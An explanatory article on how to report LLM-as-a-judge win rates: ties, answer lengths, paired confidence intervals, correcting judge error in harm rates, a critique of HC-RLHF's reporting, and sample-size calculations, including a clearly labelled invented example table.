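Whatever baseline a paper uses, it should describe the baseline's quality, giving at least its exact version, the settings used to generate its answers, their average length and its result against a well-known model. A leaderboard should also publish the baseline's informativeness, which is the share of model pairs that the baseline separates on an average prompt.

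### Report more than the win rate

Reporting wins, ties and losses separately makes a win rate easier to interpret, because 50% can mean that two systems each won half the prompts or that they tied on every one. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three collections of human votes in which 30% to 40% of comparisons ended in a tie. Ties were 37% more likely on very easy prompts and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, but the gap in strength between the two models made almost no difference. A large share of ties may therefore mean that the prompts were too easy to separate the systems. Separate counts also let readers recalculate the win rate with a different treatment of ties.

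**Answer lengths.** The average answer length for each system shows whether a gain came with longer answers. The raw win rate should appear alongside a length-controlled one, which estimates how often the judge would prefer the system's answers if they were the same length as the baseline's.

**An interval for the difference.** Many papers give each method its own margin of error, but readers need the uncertainty of the gap between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating it from the differences on single prompts. If $d_i$ is method A's result on prompt $i$ minus method B's, and $\bar d$ is the average difference, the standard error is

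$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar d)^2} .$$

Suppose that on 500 prompts method A beats the baseline 92% of the time and method B beats it 89% of the time. Both lose on 25 prompts, A alone wins on 30, and B alone wins on 15. The separate 95% intervals overlap, at 90–94% for A and 86–92% for B. Treating the two results as independent gives the 3-point gap an interval of −0.6 to 6.6 points, which includes zero. The paired formula gives 0.4 to 5.6 points, which excludes zero, because pairing removes the noise from prompts that are hard or easy for both methods.

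*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that one error bar per model can't, in general, serve for every comparison on a leaderboard. It also shows the benefit of averaging repeated answers to the same question. In one example, a paired difference was 1.7 times its standard error with a single answer per question, and 3.5 times with results averaged over five successive training checkpoints of each model.

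A report should state what its interval covers, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises. The paired formula covers the choice of prompts, but not a change of judge or another training run.

A report should state how many versions were tried, because the best of several versions tends to owe part of its score to luck. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends measuring the final comparison again on unused data if researchers have tuned the set-up or inspected it repeatedly.

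### What a safety claim needs in addition

A harmlessness win rate can hide both dangerous answers and needless refusals. A paper that reports one should also report each system's harmful-response rate, its over-refusal rate, and the win rate of a system that refuses every prompt, measured against the same baseline. This last number shows how much of the win rate a system could get without giving a useful answer.

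The harmful-response rate usually comes from a language model judge too, and the judge's mistakes matter most when harm is rare. Suppose a judge detects 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A system that gives harmful answers 4% of the time will appear to do so 8.4% of the time, since 0.90 × 4% + 0.05 × 96% = 8.4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating such error rates on a human-labelled sample and using them to correct the result. Here, the corrected rate is (8.4% − 5%) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 4%. The error rates may differ between systems, so a correction estimated on one system's answers may not suit another's.

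### A paper that reports every pair

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of a fuller report. Its method, HC-RLHF, adds a margin for statistical error to Safe RLHF's limit on average predicted harm. It then tests the finished model on new prompts and rejects it unless the upper confidence bound on its predicted harm is low enough.

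They compared HC-RLHF, Safe RLHF and the fine-tuned starting model in all three pairings. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B on 100 prompts, with win rates that count ties as half:

| Comparison | Harmlessness: wins / ties / losses | Win rate | Helpfulness: wins / ties / losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF against starting model | 77 / 17 / 6 | 85.5% | 76 / 8 / 16 | 80% |
| HC-RLHF against starting model | 85 / 8 / 7 | 89% | 87 / 2 / 11 | 88% |
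| HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF | 46 / 25 / 29 | 58.5% | 55 / 15 / 30 | 62.5% |

HC-RLHF has an 89% win rate on harmlessness, but the older method already reached 85.5% against the same baseline, and HC-RLHF beats the older method 58.5% of the time. Reporting the 89% alone would make the gain look like a large advance. The Bradley-Terry model predicts 58% for the direct comparison from the two baseline win rates, so the results are consistent.

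The layout also lets a reader calculate the intervals that the paper omits. For the direct comparison on harmlessness, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 67%, so the evidence for an improvement is borderline. The evidence is stronger on helpfulness, where the interval runs from 54% to 71%. A second base model, Qwen2.5 3B, gave similar results, with 49 wins and 33 losses on harmlessness and 57 wins and 29 losses on helpfulness, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the gains.

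Other gaps are harder for a reader to fill:

- **The judge's identity.** The main text names GPT-4, but an appendix names GPT-4o mini, a much smaller model.
- **The order of results.** The table's heading lists losses first, and the last sentence of its caption lists wins first. A reader who followed the caption would reverse every result.
- **The number of prompts.** A further test on prompts from several categories of harm gives only percentages. They match whole numbers out of 83, so the test probably had 83 prompts.
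- **Position.** The researchers showed the answers in random order, which prevents a systematic advantage but doesn't reveal how often the verdict depends on the order.
- **Tuning.** They chose two constants for their own method by experiment, but took most other settings from the original Safe RLHF paper, which used a different model.
- **Length and refusals.** The paper gives no answer lengths, no over-refusal rate and no constant-refusal control. Its measure of absolute harm comes from the same model that guided the training.

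The judge's instructions, which the paper prints in full, reduce the last concern somewhat. They call for more helpful information once an answer is safe, so a bare refusal should lose to a safe and useful reply. This requirement also makes the harmlessness score partly a measure of helpfulness.

### Rewriting "our method wins 92%"

Suppose a paper's abstract claims, "Our method wins 92% on harmlessness." Real win rates can be this high. In the summarisation test by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO and most of the competing methods won more than 90% of their comparisons.

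An honest version of the claim might read as follows. All the numbers in the paragraph and table are invented.

> The new method and DPO did not clearly differ in harmlessness, but the new method refused fewer safe requests. On 600 requests that invite harmful answers, it beat DPO on 192, tied on 240 and lost on 168, a win rate of 52% with ties counted as half (95% interval 49–55%). On 300 safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, it refused 7% and DPO refused 15%, a difference of 8 points (3–13). Both methods started from the same model, used the same data and were tuned with 24 trial settings each. One judge model compared every pair of answers in both orders. Pairs whose verdict changed with the order count as ties and make up 130 of the 240. The intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of prompts, but not from the choice of judge or from differences between training runs.

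| System (invented figures) | Wins / ties / losses against starting model | Win rate (95% interval) | Harmful answers | Safe requests refused | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 540 / 24 / 36 | 92% (90–94%) | 4% | 7% | 180 words |
| DPO | 530 / 26 / 44 | 90.5% (88–93%) | 5% | 15% | 170 words |
| Constant refusal | 480 / 72 / 48 | 86% (84–88%) | 0% | 100% | 8 words |
| Starting model | – | 50% | 80% | 2% | 150 words |

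The rewrite keeps the 92% but adds that the starting model gave harmful answers to 80% of the requests and that a program with one fixed reply would win 86%. It also makes a better case for the method than the original claim did, because it shows that the method refuses less than half as many safe requests as DPO. A harmlessness win rate could not have shown that advantage.

### What to keep when the budget is small

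The rewritten report needs four comparisons on 600 prompts in both orders, or 4,800 verdicts, while the original claim needed only 600. An AlpacaEval run of 805 verdicts costs less than $10, so at that rate 4,800 would cost less than $60. Tuning the competitor is likely to cost far more, because the grid of settings that Gorbatovski and colleagues searched takes at least 24 training runs for each method.

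It costs nothing to report the counts of wins, ties and losses, the answer lengths, the exact version of the judge and the paired interval, so a limited budget is no reason to leave them out.

If money is short, most of it should go to the direct comparison with the competitor. The comparison with the starting model can use a small sample because its result is lopsided. In the invented example, 100 prompts would estimate the 92% win rate to within about 5 points. The constant refusal may need no verdicts, since the starting model's harmful-response rate gives a rough estimate of the refusal's score.

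With a fixed number of judgments, researchers can also show each pair once, in random order, and use twice as many prompts. If the judge usually gives the same verdict in both orders, this gives a more precise win rate than judging half as many prompts in both orders. If the order often decides the verdict, judging both orders is better. Judging a few dozen pairs both ways will show which case applies.

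Adding a second judge often helps more than adding prompts. Anand estimates that two judges on 500 prompts can detect a difference of 7.5 points, while one judge can't detect a difference smaller than 9.2 points with any number of prompts.

Human judges are much more expensive, so it helps to calculate the required number in advance. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the approximation

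$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

for a 90% chance of detecting a true win rate of $p$. A win rate of 70% takes about 66 judgments, 60% takes 263 and 55% takes 1,052. These numbers leave out ties, so if a third of comparisons end in a tie, the last figure rises to nearly 1,600.

Lee suggests estimating $p$ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. A pilot that size can identify a large advantage but gives little information about a small one. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 judgments gives a win rate of 56%, which implies a full study of 731 judgments. But the 95% interval runs from 42% to 70%, so the true requirement could be under 100 or many thousands. If researchers can't collect enough judgments, Lee advises them to describe the comparison as underpowered, because failing to find a difference would not show that the two systems are equal.
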